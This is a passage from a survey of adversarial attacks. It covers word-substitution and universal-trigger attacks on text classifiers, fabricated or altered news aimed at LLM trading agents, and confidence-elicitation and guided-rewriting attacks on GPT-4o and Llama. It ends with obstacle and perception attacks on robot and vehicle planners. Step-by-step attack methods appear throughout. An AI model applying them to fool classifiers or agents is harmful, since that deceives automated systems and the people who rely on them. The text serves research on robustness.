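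The replacements can look ordinary, as in an MR sentence that complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", WordLSTM labelled the sentence positive. Not all replacements are so close in meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

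Which words the attack changes matters far more than how many. When Jin and colleagues had the attack pick words at random, but change the same share of words and replace them in the same way, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the attack used ranked words. Random noise was similarly weak against images and pedestrian forecasts. The sentence filter weakens the attack only slightly. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the attack made replacements such as "diction" for "expressive".

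BERT was both the most accurate of the three classifiers and the hardest to fool. Three classifiers are too few to establish a link between accuracy and robustness for text, and tests on trajectory predictors showed no such link.

The altered reviews transferred poorly between classifiers. When Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that fooled one classifier and gave them to the other two, those two misclassified between 9.8% and 25.1% of them. These classifiers already get about one unaltered review in ten wrong, so the changes had almost no effect at the low end of that range. On IMDB, reviews altered to fool WordLSTM transferred slightly better on average than those altered to fool BERT, although the team concludes that texts altered to fool the most accurate model transfer best. An attacker who cannot query the real target, or who sees its labels but not its scores, would therefore have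 much less success with this method than the team had in its main experiments.

### One phrase for many reviews

All these attacks start afresh for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a short phrase that pushes a classifier towards a chosen label whatever text follows it. If t is a text from the dataset D, ỹ the label that the attacker wants and L the loss measured against that label, the trigger a is the phrase that minimises the average loss:

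$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[L(f(a \text{ followed by } t),\, \tilde{y})\big]$$

The search begins with "the the the" in front of each review in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to list the best replacements for each of the three words. It tries these on the batch, keeps the most effective combinations and repeats with further batches until the phrase stops improving. The team excluded a list of sentiment words to prevent trivial solutions such as "amazing".

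On short film reviews, the search found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut a recurrent classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. For a classifier that builds its embeddings from letters, a four-character string that wasn't a real word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

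The attacker needs a model's gradients to compute the trigger, but anybody can then paste it in front of a review without access to the classifier. Wallace and colleagues report that, for every task they tried, triggers can also work on models not used to find them. In a related task, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, putting "nobody" before the second sentence reduced the accuracy of two models from 89% to almost zero on pairs where it did follow. The accuracy of a third model, which the team had not used in the search, fell from 91% to 0.5%.

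Triggers avoid one difficulty of synonym attacks because they leave every word of the original review in place. Adding three irrelevant words to the start of a delighted review doesn't change its sentiment, so the old label remains correct. But triggers look absurd, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) observes that people can easily detect them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to the search, which updates each word separately. Later attacks generate the words together so that the phrase reads more naturally. A trigger only needs to escape a reader's notice if someone reads the text before the classifier's decision takes effect, and automatic systems often process text that nobody checks.

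### Tweets, headlines and trades

Some trading programs use tweets or news headlines to predict whether a share price will rise, and anyone can post a tweet. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three models that predict the next day's movement of 88 shares from tweets and past prices. Attackers cannot edit other people's tweets, so they quote a genuine tweet with one word altered, and the model reads both. In one example, a tweet about the mining company BHP said that details of a demerger were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the prediction of one model, Stocknet, from up to down.

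The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement. These are yes-or-no choices, which have no gradient. Xie and colleagues therefore allow fractions, so that a word can be, say, 30% selected. They run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the fractions, then round to the options with the highest values. They also tried a greedy search that improves the three choices in turn.

The better of the two searches flipped 16.4% to 19.7% of correct predictions, depending on the model, while random word changes flipped 4.5% to 11.9%. These rates are far below TextFooler's, partly because the original tweet remains in the input along with many others. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original.

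In a trading simulation over about two years, starting with $10,000, the attack left an investor who followed Stocknet about $3,200 worse off. The team did not run the simulation with random word changes, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the careful choice of words. The reported success rates also cover only predictions that turned out to be correct. A real attacker does not know tomorrow's prices and would sometimes flip a wrong prediction, which helps the investor. If the simulated attacks also targeted only correct predictions, the simulation overstates the loss.

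Models built for financial text are vulnerable too. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% attack success rate on models such as FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. The attack first searches among embeddings for words that mislead the model, without regard to readability, and then rewrites the result as fluent text.

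Headlines can also mislead a model while looking unchanged to people. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated a trading system that combines a price forecast with the sentiment of headlines, and altered the headlines about one company on a single day. In one version, they replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". FinBERT then failed to assign the headline to the right stock 99% of the time, so good news about the company had no effect. In the other, they added a clause about severe losses and layoffs, hidden from readers of the web page by its formatting, and this misled FinBERT 67% of the time.

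Over the 14 months of the simulation, one day of altered headlines reduced the system's total return by about 3.5% on average, and in the worst case it cut the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. The system still made a profit, so its owners might not notice the attack. The attacker must be able to change a headline, for instance as a dishonest editor, but needs no access to the trading system. The hidden clause is weak evidence that the sentiment model itself is vulnerable, though, because the text it received did report losses and "negative" was a reasonable label. The mistake was to pass the model words that no reader could see.

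Other attacks target trading agents, in which a large language model reads the news and decides what to buy or sell. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) makes small changes to financial texts to exploit known biases in how people make decisions, and uses the agent's reactions to improve those changes. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the attack succeeded in 26.67% of cases in simulated Bitcoin trading, and that it worked less well when the agent could compare the text with past prices.

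Wang and Saxena fabricated news instead of altering real news. Their attacker can only post in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. In about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks, fabricated posts changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, and two posts of about 30 words did so for all 15 stocks. Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success, so the 62% can include cases where the agent only bought more or less than it otherwise would have.

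An agent that sells after reading a false report of a chief executive's arrest has understood the text but believed a lie, which is a different failure from misreading "horrific acting" as praise. People also believe false reports. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares lost an estimated 136 billion dollars in value within three minutes. But one of Wang and Saxena's results resembles a word attack. When they removed a named source or a tag such as "BREAKING" from posts with a 100% success rate, without changing the false claim, the rate fell to zero.

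## Whether the changed text keeps its meaning, and how large language models respond

Researchers usually count a word attack as a success when the classifier's label changes, but the new label may be correct. If an attack changes "expensive" to "cheap" in a hotel review and the label moves from negative to positive, the classifier has classified the new text correctly and the attack has failed. Trajectory prediction has the same problem when a car on the crafted path could no longer follow its recorded future path. The problem is easier to resolve with text, because researchers can ask people what the new label should be.

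Much of the disagreement about how well word attacks work comes from researchers applying different standards to the changed text. For a sentiment classifier's new prediction to count as an error, the text only has to express the same sentiment as before. If a complaint about terrible acting becomes a complaint about terrible lighting, the meaning has changed but "negative" is still the right label. An attacker who wants readers to receive the original message also needs the text to keep its meaning, and one who worries that readers will look closely needs it to be grammatical and natural.

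### Stricter limits and fewer successes

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) required a changed text to fool the model and meet four linguistic conditions, including keeping the meaning and adding no grammatical errors. They examined two synonym attacks and found that the changed texts often did not keep their meaning and 38% contained new grammatical errors.

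Such attacks reject a replacement if an automatic similarity score is too low. Morris and colleagues surveyed people to find what cut-off would preserve meaning, and concluded that it had to be significantly higher for both the swapped words and the whole sentences. With limits that better protected meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

So most of the successes depended on loose limits. But the fall does not prove that classifiers can withstand valid changes, because a higher cut-off may also reject good replacements. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested how well the automatic checks distinguish good replacements from bad ones. It judged the replacements using WordNet, a database that lists a word's synonyms separately for each sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example,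 "recommend" means to express a good opinion. "Commend" is a synonym in that sense, but "urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means to push for something.

One check, the similarity of word embeddings, scored 0.98 at separating right-sense synonyms from opposites, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It scored only 0.63 at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because those forms tend to be more similar to the original than true synonyms are. Raising the minimum similarity therefore discards true synonyms and keeps wrong verb forms.

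Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs to a wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news texts. LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used, reported only 0.97 errors per text. The sentence filter was also poor at detecting changes in meaning. Replacing words with their opposites left the similarity score about as high as replacing them with synonyms. Even with ten words swapped for random common ones, the score stayed at roughly 0.8, and attacks often set the cut-off at about 0.85 or lower.

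Chiang and Lee also classified the word replacements that one attack, PWWS, made in 4,140 news reports. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet without considering which sense of the word the text uses. Of the 26,600 words it replaced, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% a synonym in the wrong sense, and about 3.8% another form of the same word. Attacks that look for replacements among word embeddings have even worse candidates to choose from. A word's 30 nearest neighbours included only 0.22 right-sense synonyms on average.

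These counts come from a dictionary, and a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym. The classifier's task was to sort news by topic, and a wrong word seldom changes an article's topic. If "match" in a football report becomes "lucifer", an old word for a match that lights a fire, the sentence is nonsense but the report is still about sport. Most of the replacements were clearly not synonyms, but the counts don't show how often the classifier's new label was wrong.

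### People as attackers and as judges

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked readers whether the changed text kept its meaning. They first had people attack a sentiment classifier by hand, since a person who understands the text might find better replacements than a program. The 43 participants worked on 170 film reviews from IMDB. They could only replace single words, had to preserve the sentiment and the grammar, and saw how the classifier responded after every change. Colours showed them which words influenced it most. The classifier was RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as BERT, which labelled 93.8% of unaltered reviews correctly.

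The team ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews: TextFooler, BAE, SememePSO and a faster version of the genetic attack. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and SememePSO combines a dictionary of basic units of meaning with particle swarm optimisation. A separate group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the texts on a five-point scale, and another 120 rated how natural they sounded. Each text received three or four ratings on average. The team counted grammatical errors with LanguageTool, which probably undercounts them.

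| Attacker | Reviews with flipped label | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Loss of naturalness (points out of 5) | Reviews with added grammatical errors | Queries per valid flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
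| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People needed very few queries, but their texts preserved the sentiment least often. In a practice round with no requirement to preserve anything, they flipped 86% of labels. With the requirement, they flipped 49%, and many of those flips violated it. Researchers with experience in language processing flipped even fewer.

When people changed reviews to flip a classifier's label, 90% of the reviews that failed to flip it kept their sentiment, compared with 58% of those that succeeded. For the genetic attack, the shares were 98% and 86%. An accurate classifier's label usually changes when the sentiment does, so a search for flipped labels tends to select changes that altered the sentiment. Checking a random sample of an attack's synonyms would therefore overstate how often its successful changes preserve meaning.

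*Double Perturbation* (2021) points to the same effect. Its attack makes small changes to existing sentences to find new ones in which a synonym swap flips the classifier's label. Annotators judged the sentiment before and after the swap for 100 successful attacks. The swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the new ones.

TextFooler still did very well by the sentiment standard. If 93% of its flips were valid, it caused a real mistake on about 92% of the reviews. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the team excluded 80 texts from across the study whose average rating was exactly neutral. The writer of one review called a film one of the dullest they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier switched its label to positive. The raters gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because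 the rest was hostile.

"Neatest" does not mean "dullest", so this attack changed the meaning of the text. The result is therefore consistent with the finding by Hauser and colleagues that almost none of the word attacks they analysed preserved meaning. One bad synonym rarely outweighs all the other signs of the writer's opinion in a long review, but in a one-sentence review the replaced word may be the only sign of that opinion. The evidence that word attacks cause real mistakes is therefore better for long reviews than for the one-sentence reviews on which researchers often test them.

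### Asking a language model how sure it is

Large language models can classify sentiment without special training, because a user can simply ask whether a review is positive or negative. TextFooler doesn't work on a model that returns only text, since it needs a score for each label. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, obtain a substitute for the score by asking the model how confident it is. The attack runs as follows:

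1. Ask the model for 20 guesses at the sentiment of a text.
2. In a second query, ask for its confidence in each guess, on five levels from "lowest" to "highest".
3. Turn the levels into one to five points and add up the points for each label.
4. Pick up to five words at random. For each one, try a list of near-synonyms and discard any version that an automatic check finds too different from the original.
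5. Keep a replacement if it lowers the score of the current label, and stop when the label flips.

If $\alpha_c$ is the total for label c, the score of that label is its share of all the points:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Suppose the model returns 15 "positive" guesses with high confidence (four points each) and 5 "negative" guesses with low confidence (two points each). Ignoring some small constants that the method adds, "positive" has 60 of 70 points, a score of 86%. If a synonym lowers this score to 70%, the attack keeps the synonym, although the label has not changed yet. An attacker who sees only labels could not tell that the synonym had helped.

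The method depends on the model's stated confidence carrying some information. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average for Llama-3-8B and 15 for Mistral-7B. These confidence estimates were imprecise but good enough to guide the search.

The table compares the confidence attack with SSPAttack, which uses only labels. SSPAttack begins with a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then restores as many words as it can. The confidence attack, shown in the last column, ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the model's stated confidence, then replaces the most influential first.

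| Model, on SST-2 | SSPAttack | Confidence attack, random words | Confidence attack, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.1% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 14.6% | 28.4% |

The attack with ranked words could also change up to ten words and choose from more synonyms when it targeted GPT-4o, so that column does not show that GPT-4o is as easy to fool as Llama-3-8B. The percentages for GPT-4o also imply that it was tested on about 100 sentences, compared with 500 for the other two models. On Llama-3-8B, successful attacks with random words took about 26 queries on average, while SSPAttack took 83.

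These rates are far below the 87% of correct predictions that TextFooler flipped for BERT on similar sentences. Part of the difference may come from the models, but TextFooler also had access to exact scores and was not limited to changing five words. Formento and colleagues found higher rates when they let the models answer with some randomness, 35.8% for Llama-3-8B and 25.6% for Mistral-7B. Some of those flips may be chance, since sampled answers can vary even when the text stays the same.

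No human raters checked the altered sentences. The only test of meaning was a similarity score of at least 0.84 from the sentence encoder that Chiang and Lee had found so insensitive, and the published examples look doubtful. One changes "a refreshingly serious look" at young women to "a blithely serious heed", which moves the label from positive to negative. "Heed" is ungrammatical there, and "blithely" suggests carelessness, so a reader might, like the model, find the sentence less favourable. In another, a film that was "good enough" becomes "appropriate enough". Llama-3-8B had given "negative" a score of 48% before the change, and readers might well disagree about that sentence too. The rates in the table are best read as upper limits on how often this attack caused a real mistake.

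### Rewriting the whole text

Replacing single words is a severe restriction when a language model can rewrite an entire message. In November 2025, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to attack GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in this way. They did not test sentiment. The classifiers had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims, but the question is the same: does a judgement change when the wording changes and the meaning does not? (Hiding an instruction to the model in the text is a different attack, because it replaces the task that the model was given.)

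In the main version of the attack, one language model explains why the classifier gave its label, writes instructions for removing those reasons, follows them to rewrite the text, and scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. If the label has not flipped or the similarity is below the cut-off (6 for Llama-3-70B, 7 for GPT-4o), the attack repeats with this feedback, for up to eight rounds. The team drew 100 texts for most tasks and 300 for one of the two spam collections, and attacked those that the classifier had labelled correctly.

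| Task | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 65.5% |
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Spam, second collection | 61.3% | 47.4% |

An older attack, in which a language model adds typing errors, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without such guidance, succeeded on at most 1.15% of the same texts against either model. The high rates in the table come from guided and much freer rewriting.

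That freedom makes validity the main problem. In one example, a tweet calls a woman "this bitch" and rates her as a six out of ten. The rewriting model, instructed to remove any hateful or offensive language, changed the phrase to "this person". A classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. In another example, the original text claimed that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company, and the rewrite claimed that he supported the guarantee. Either claim could be false while the other is true.

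Sultana and colleagues inspected the texts themselves, without independent raters, and reported that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive. Some of the false news items contained invented scenarios but still received high similarity scores. Llama-3-70B also gave high scores to spam that retained only fragments of the original.

Spam provides better evidence of real mistakes, at least in some cases. One message urges the reader to call a freephone number about an important announcement. The rewritten version politely mentions changes to a monthly bill and asks the reader to call the same number. Its wording has little in common with the original, but it serves the sender's purpose just as well, so the classifier is wrong to label it "not spam". Other rewritten messages lost their links and phone numbers. A spammer could put these back, but the classifier might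 then recognise the message as spam.

The rewritten texts also fooled classifiers that were not used in the attack, in 68% to 100% of cases. For hate speech, a simple explanation is that any good classifier should pass a tweet without the hateful words, so high transfer is weaker evidence than usual that different models share a weakness.

All the language models in these two studies date from 2024, so the success rates may not hold for models released since. Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to grow stronger as language models improve, because better models will write better disguises. Better models may also be harder to mislead, and neither study measures which effect is larger. Checking how many of the flips were real mistakes would be relatively cheap, since Mozes and colleagues paid their raters £1.50 each to judge 30 texts.

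## Attacks on motion planners and path search

In most of the driving attacks so far, the planner responded correctly to a false forecast. An attacker can also target the planner itself, by placing an obstacle in the robot's way or falsifying the planner's information about the surroundings. Which attacks are possible depends on how the planner works. Some planners adjust a path until further changes no longer improve it. Others search a graph of possible positions, follow written rules, or are neural networks trained on recorded driving. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists collisions, unstable motion and unsafe task execution as the dangers of attacks on planning, but many of the attacks in this section only delay or stop a robot.

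A halt or a detour counts as a planner's failure only if a clearly better plan was available given the information the planner had. If that information was false, the fault is in whatever supplied it.

### Making the optimisation problem hard

An optimising planner starts with a rough path and improves it in many small steps. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, study planners that solve a problem of this form:

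$$\min_x \; w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)$$

Here $x$ is the path, $J_d$ penalises undesirable motion such as jerks, $J_c$ penalises coming too close to obstacles, $a$ is the obstacles' positions, and $w_d$ and $w_c$ are weights. A second robot in the same space is also an obstacle, so whoever steers it controls part of $a$ and can change the function that the planner minimises.

The attacker tries to make this problem badly conditioned, which means that the cost curves sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. A simple example with two variables is

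$$f(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u^2 + 100\,v^2)$$

The function (u² + 100v²)/2 has its minimum at u = v = 0. Its curvature is 1 along u and 100 along v, so the condition number, their ratio, is 100. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, (u, 100v), from the current point. If the multiple is larger than 0.02, v overshoots zero by more at every step. With a multiple of 0.01, v reaches zero in one step, but u shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1, a single step could reach the minimum. For a path with many variables, the condition number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives divided by the smallest. A robot that has to replan while moving may run out of time before it solves a badly conditioned problem.

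An attacker without access to the planner cannot calculate the condition number. Vemprala and Kapoor instead used something the attacker can see, the angle by which the target turns away from its normal course, on the intuition that large detours indicate a sensitive problem. They first searched for the adversary's best position with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. This was slow, so in the main experiments they used a simple rule that places the adversary opposite whatever the target is avoiding. If the target swerves left around a pillar, the adversary moves to the target's left, so that the target has an obstacle on each side.

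The team simulated attacks on Loco and Fast, two planners for small drones, on a map crowded with obstacles. The adversary and the target both knew the map and each other's position, and the adversary could not move faster than the target. The table shows how often the target reached its goal in 100 trials. The conservative settings give more weight to avoiding collisions.

| Planner and optimisation method | Settings | Without adversary | With adversary |
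|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% |

In nearly all the failures, the target hit a fixed obstacle rather than the adversary. When the adversary moved in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal 90% of the time, so the adversary's choice of position matters. On a map with few obstacles, the attack made the optimiser take more steps but rarely caused a collision.

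It is less clear that bad conditioning caused the collisions. Loco's condition number occasionally became very high during attacks, but the paper does not show that these spikes led to crashes. The three optimisation methods also estimate the curvature and partly correct for it, so bad conditioning affects them less than it affects the gradient descent in the example. The paper also mentions a local minimum as a possible cause. Obstacles on both sides push the path in opposite directions, and the optimiser settles on a bad path that no small change improves. The target also moved at constant speed, so it could not stop and wait as a real drone could.

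Vemprala and Kapoor blame the vulnerability on iterative optimisation in general, not on these two planners. They suggest choosing from a set of ready-made movements or using a neural network instead.

### Obstacles on a route

A* is a standard method for finding a route on a map divided into cells. It builds partial routes from the start and always extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. If the estimates are never too high, the first route to reach the goal has the lowest cost. An attacker can still change the map, although A* has no optimisation problem that could be made badly conditioned.

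In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked A* path search with malicious software on the robot. The software reads the planned route, tries an obstacle at each point along it, and runs A* again each time. It then writes the obstacle that causes the longest detour into the robot's cost map, without changing anything in the room.

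The team tested the attack on a simulated wheeled robot travelling to 23 places in a warehouse, and on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, on three small maps.

| Map | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (simulated) | 17.78 s | 36% |
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 2% |
| T-wall | 1.57 s | 10% |

The delay depends mainly on whether there is another route of similar length. In the tunnel, the false obstacle forced the robot to take a completely different route, while on the turn it caused almost no delay. The paper reports a 100% success rate on all three real maps, including the turn, so the delays are much more informative than the success rates. The rate in the warehouse was lower, at 91.3%, because the software searched for the best position while the robot was moving and sometimes placed the obstacle too late.

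In all of these tests, A* correctly found a good route for the map it received, but the map was false. The weakness is that other software on the robot could write to the map, and a different route planner would have the same problem.

An attacker can stop a planner with physical obstacles, without access to its software. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) block a robot arm with a few boxes, each five centimetres across. The arm has seven joints, and a grid with 100 positions per joint would have 100 trillion cells. Planners for such arms therefore try random joint positions and connect pairs that the arm can move between without a collision.

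The attacker needs to know the arm's geometry, the scene and the goal, but nothing about the planner. The method samples 15,000 collision-free postures of the arm and records how often the arm occupies each small cube of space. It gives more weight to postures that leave the arm more freedom to move and more distance from obstacles. It then places the boxes one at a time, each where it covers the most remaining weight, and keeps them at least 10 centimetres from the start and the goal. Calculating the weights takes about 21 minutes, but choosing the box positions for a new task takes 1.3 seconds.

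Tang and colleagues tested three planners in three simulated scenes, with 500 runs for each combination. The planners found a path in 22% to 65% of runs when the attack placed three boxes, and in none when it placed five. With five randomly placed boxes, they found a path in 73% to 99% of runs.

The paper describes the result with five boxes as a complete blockage, but each planner had only five seconds, so it may have missed a narrow gap. If no path was left, "no path found" was the right answer. Giving the planners much more time would help distinguish the two explanations.

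The boxes also worked against two learned systems, OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. With three boxes placed by the attack, OpenVLA never reached the goal and π0.5 reached it 14.2% of the time. With three boxes at random positions, the rates were 43.6% and 58.4%. Using a neural network is therefore not a simple defence against obstacle attacks. The learned systems also failed in a worse way than the ordinary planners, which reported that they had found no path. The learned systems often slowed down, drifted into a box, and then moved back and forth or got stuck, though the paper does not count how often this happened. Touching a box was a mistake even if the boxes had made the task impossible.

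### Rules that are too cautious

Commercial driving systems mostly use written rules to decide when to drive on, stop or change lanes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched two versions of Baidu Apollo and one of Autoware for situations in which ordinary objects near the road make such rules stop a vehicle unnecessarily.

Apollo's rule for following a lane shows the problem. The software adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to the side of every stationary object, even one outside the lane. Suppose the lane is 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for US city streets, and a cardboard box stands just outside it on each side. The software then calculates the free width as

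$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

Apollo's default vehicle width is 2.11 metres, so the software treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle stops and stays there. The rule applies even if the boxes are up to five metres apart along the road.

The vehicle could pass between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side, and a human driver would probably slow down and drive through. Autoware's margin is three times as large, 1.2 metres, so the boxes can be more than 80 centimetres outside the same lane. In a simulation with the complete Autoware system, the vehicle stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The team confirmed from the code that it would never move.

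They found this and similar flaws with a program called PlanFuzz. For each driving situation, a person first writes down a condition under which the vehicle should keep driving, such as all stationary objects being outside the lane. PlanFuzz then generates objects that satisfy the condition and runs the planner. The decision to drive or stop doesn't show how close the objects came to causing a stop, so PlanFuzz also checks the comparisons inside the planner's code. In the lane example, it measures how far the calculated free width exceeds the vehicle's width, a difference that shrinks gradually as a box approaches the lane. An evolutionary search keeps the objects that come closest to causing a stop and varies them further.

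PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code to find a flaw, but an attacker who already knows about one needs only the objects to exploit it. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it tried objects at random. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, eight of which could prevent a vehicle from reaching its destination. The table shows some of these flaws.

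| Object | What the vehicle is doing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes outside the lane | Following a narrow lane | Stops permanently |
| Bicycle parked off the road | Waiting at a stop sign | Never drives on |
| Pedestrian standing near a crossing | Passing a junction with traffic lights | Stops permanently |
| Car following close to the left lane line | Changing lanes | Gives up the lane change |
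| Box beside the road | Passing a parked lorry | Stays behind the lorry |

The parked bicycle attack works because Apollo keeps a list of road users who reached the stop sign first and lets them go before it. The bicycle is on that list but never leaves, so Apollo keeps waiting. The box beside the road exploits what is probably a coding error in the check for objects blocking the sensors' view. Most of the other flaws come from rules that work as written but are stricter than normal driving requires.

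Whether a response is too cautious depends on the conditions the team wrote down. The response to the boxes is clearly too cautious, since the lane is empty. The pedestrian case is less clear, because a careful driver may well wait for someone standing at a crossing, though not indefinitely.

Similar stops have happened without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that did not block the road. They suspect the planner because the vehicle's display showed the cones correctly, but Waymo has not published a cause. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

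### Perception errors that look harmless

A planner can also fail because of small errors in the list of objects it receives. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that would cause a crash although standard measures rated the perception as very good. If e is the set of errors, m(e) the perception score and r(e) a number that falls below zero when the vehicle breaks a driving rule, the attack solves

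$$\max_{e} \; m(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(e) < 0$$

The attack needs no gradients. Like the yes-or-no attack on trajectory predictors, it starts with a gross change that works and then makes it smaller:

1. Hide one of the other cars from the planner for the whole drive, and check whether the vehicle crashes.
2. If it does, repeatedly shorten the period in which the car is hidden, as long as the crash still happens.
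3. Restore some of the hidden detections, with small random errors in position and heading.
4. Keep the change if the perception score rises and the vehicle still crashes. Then go back to step 3.

The team ran five scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The vehicle replanned as it drove, but the other cars repeated fixed movements. The overtaking and the two turns used an optimising planner, and the other two scenarios used a planner based on a formula for keeping a safe distance. The score is the nuScenes detection score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their positions, headings and other properties.

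| Scenario | Missed detections | Average position error | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | 0 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors of a few centimetres were enough to cause a crash. Most of the attacks had higher scores than 99% of those that BEVFusion, a real object detector, achieved on recorded drives. Causing a crash when the vehicle was following a car took far more missed detections, perhaps because the vehicle only has to adjust its speed.

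Some of the crashes were partly due to the tracker between the detector and the planner. Some attacks shifted the position errors step by step in a way that caused tracking errors.

The team then added random changes to the harmful errors. The share of drives that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Most errors close to the harmful ones are therefore harmless.

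This matters for how likely such a crash is by accident. A statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes rated the harmful errors as fairly typical. But the total probability of a crash also depends on how many errors are harmful:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \int_F p(e)\,de$$

Here F is the set of harmful errors and p(e) is how likely error e is. If F is small enough, crashes are rare even when every error in it looks typical. Nobody can calculate F for a realistic planner, so the team could not say whether the total risk was acceptable. Before the attack, they had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of errors caused no crash in any scenario. Even an independent test of that size would rule out only crash rates above about 3% per scenario with 95% confidence, and a road vehicle has to be far safer than that.

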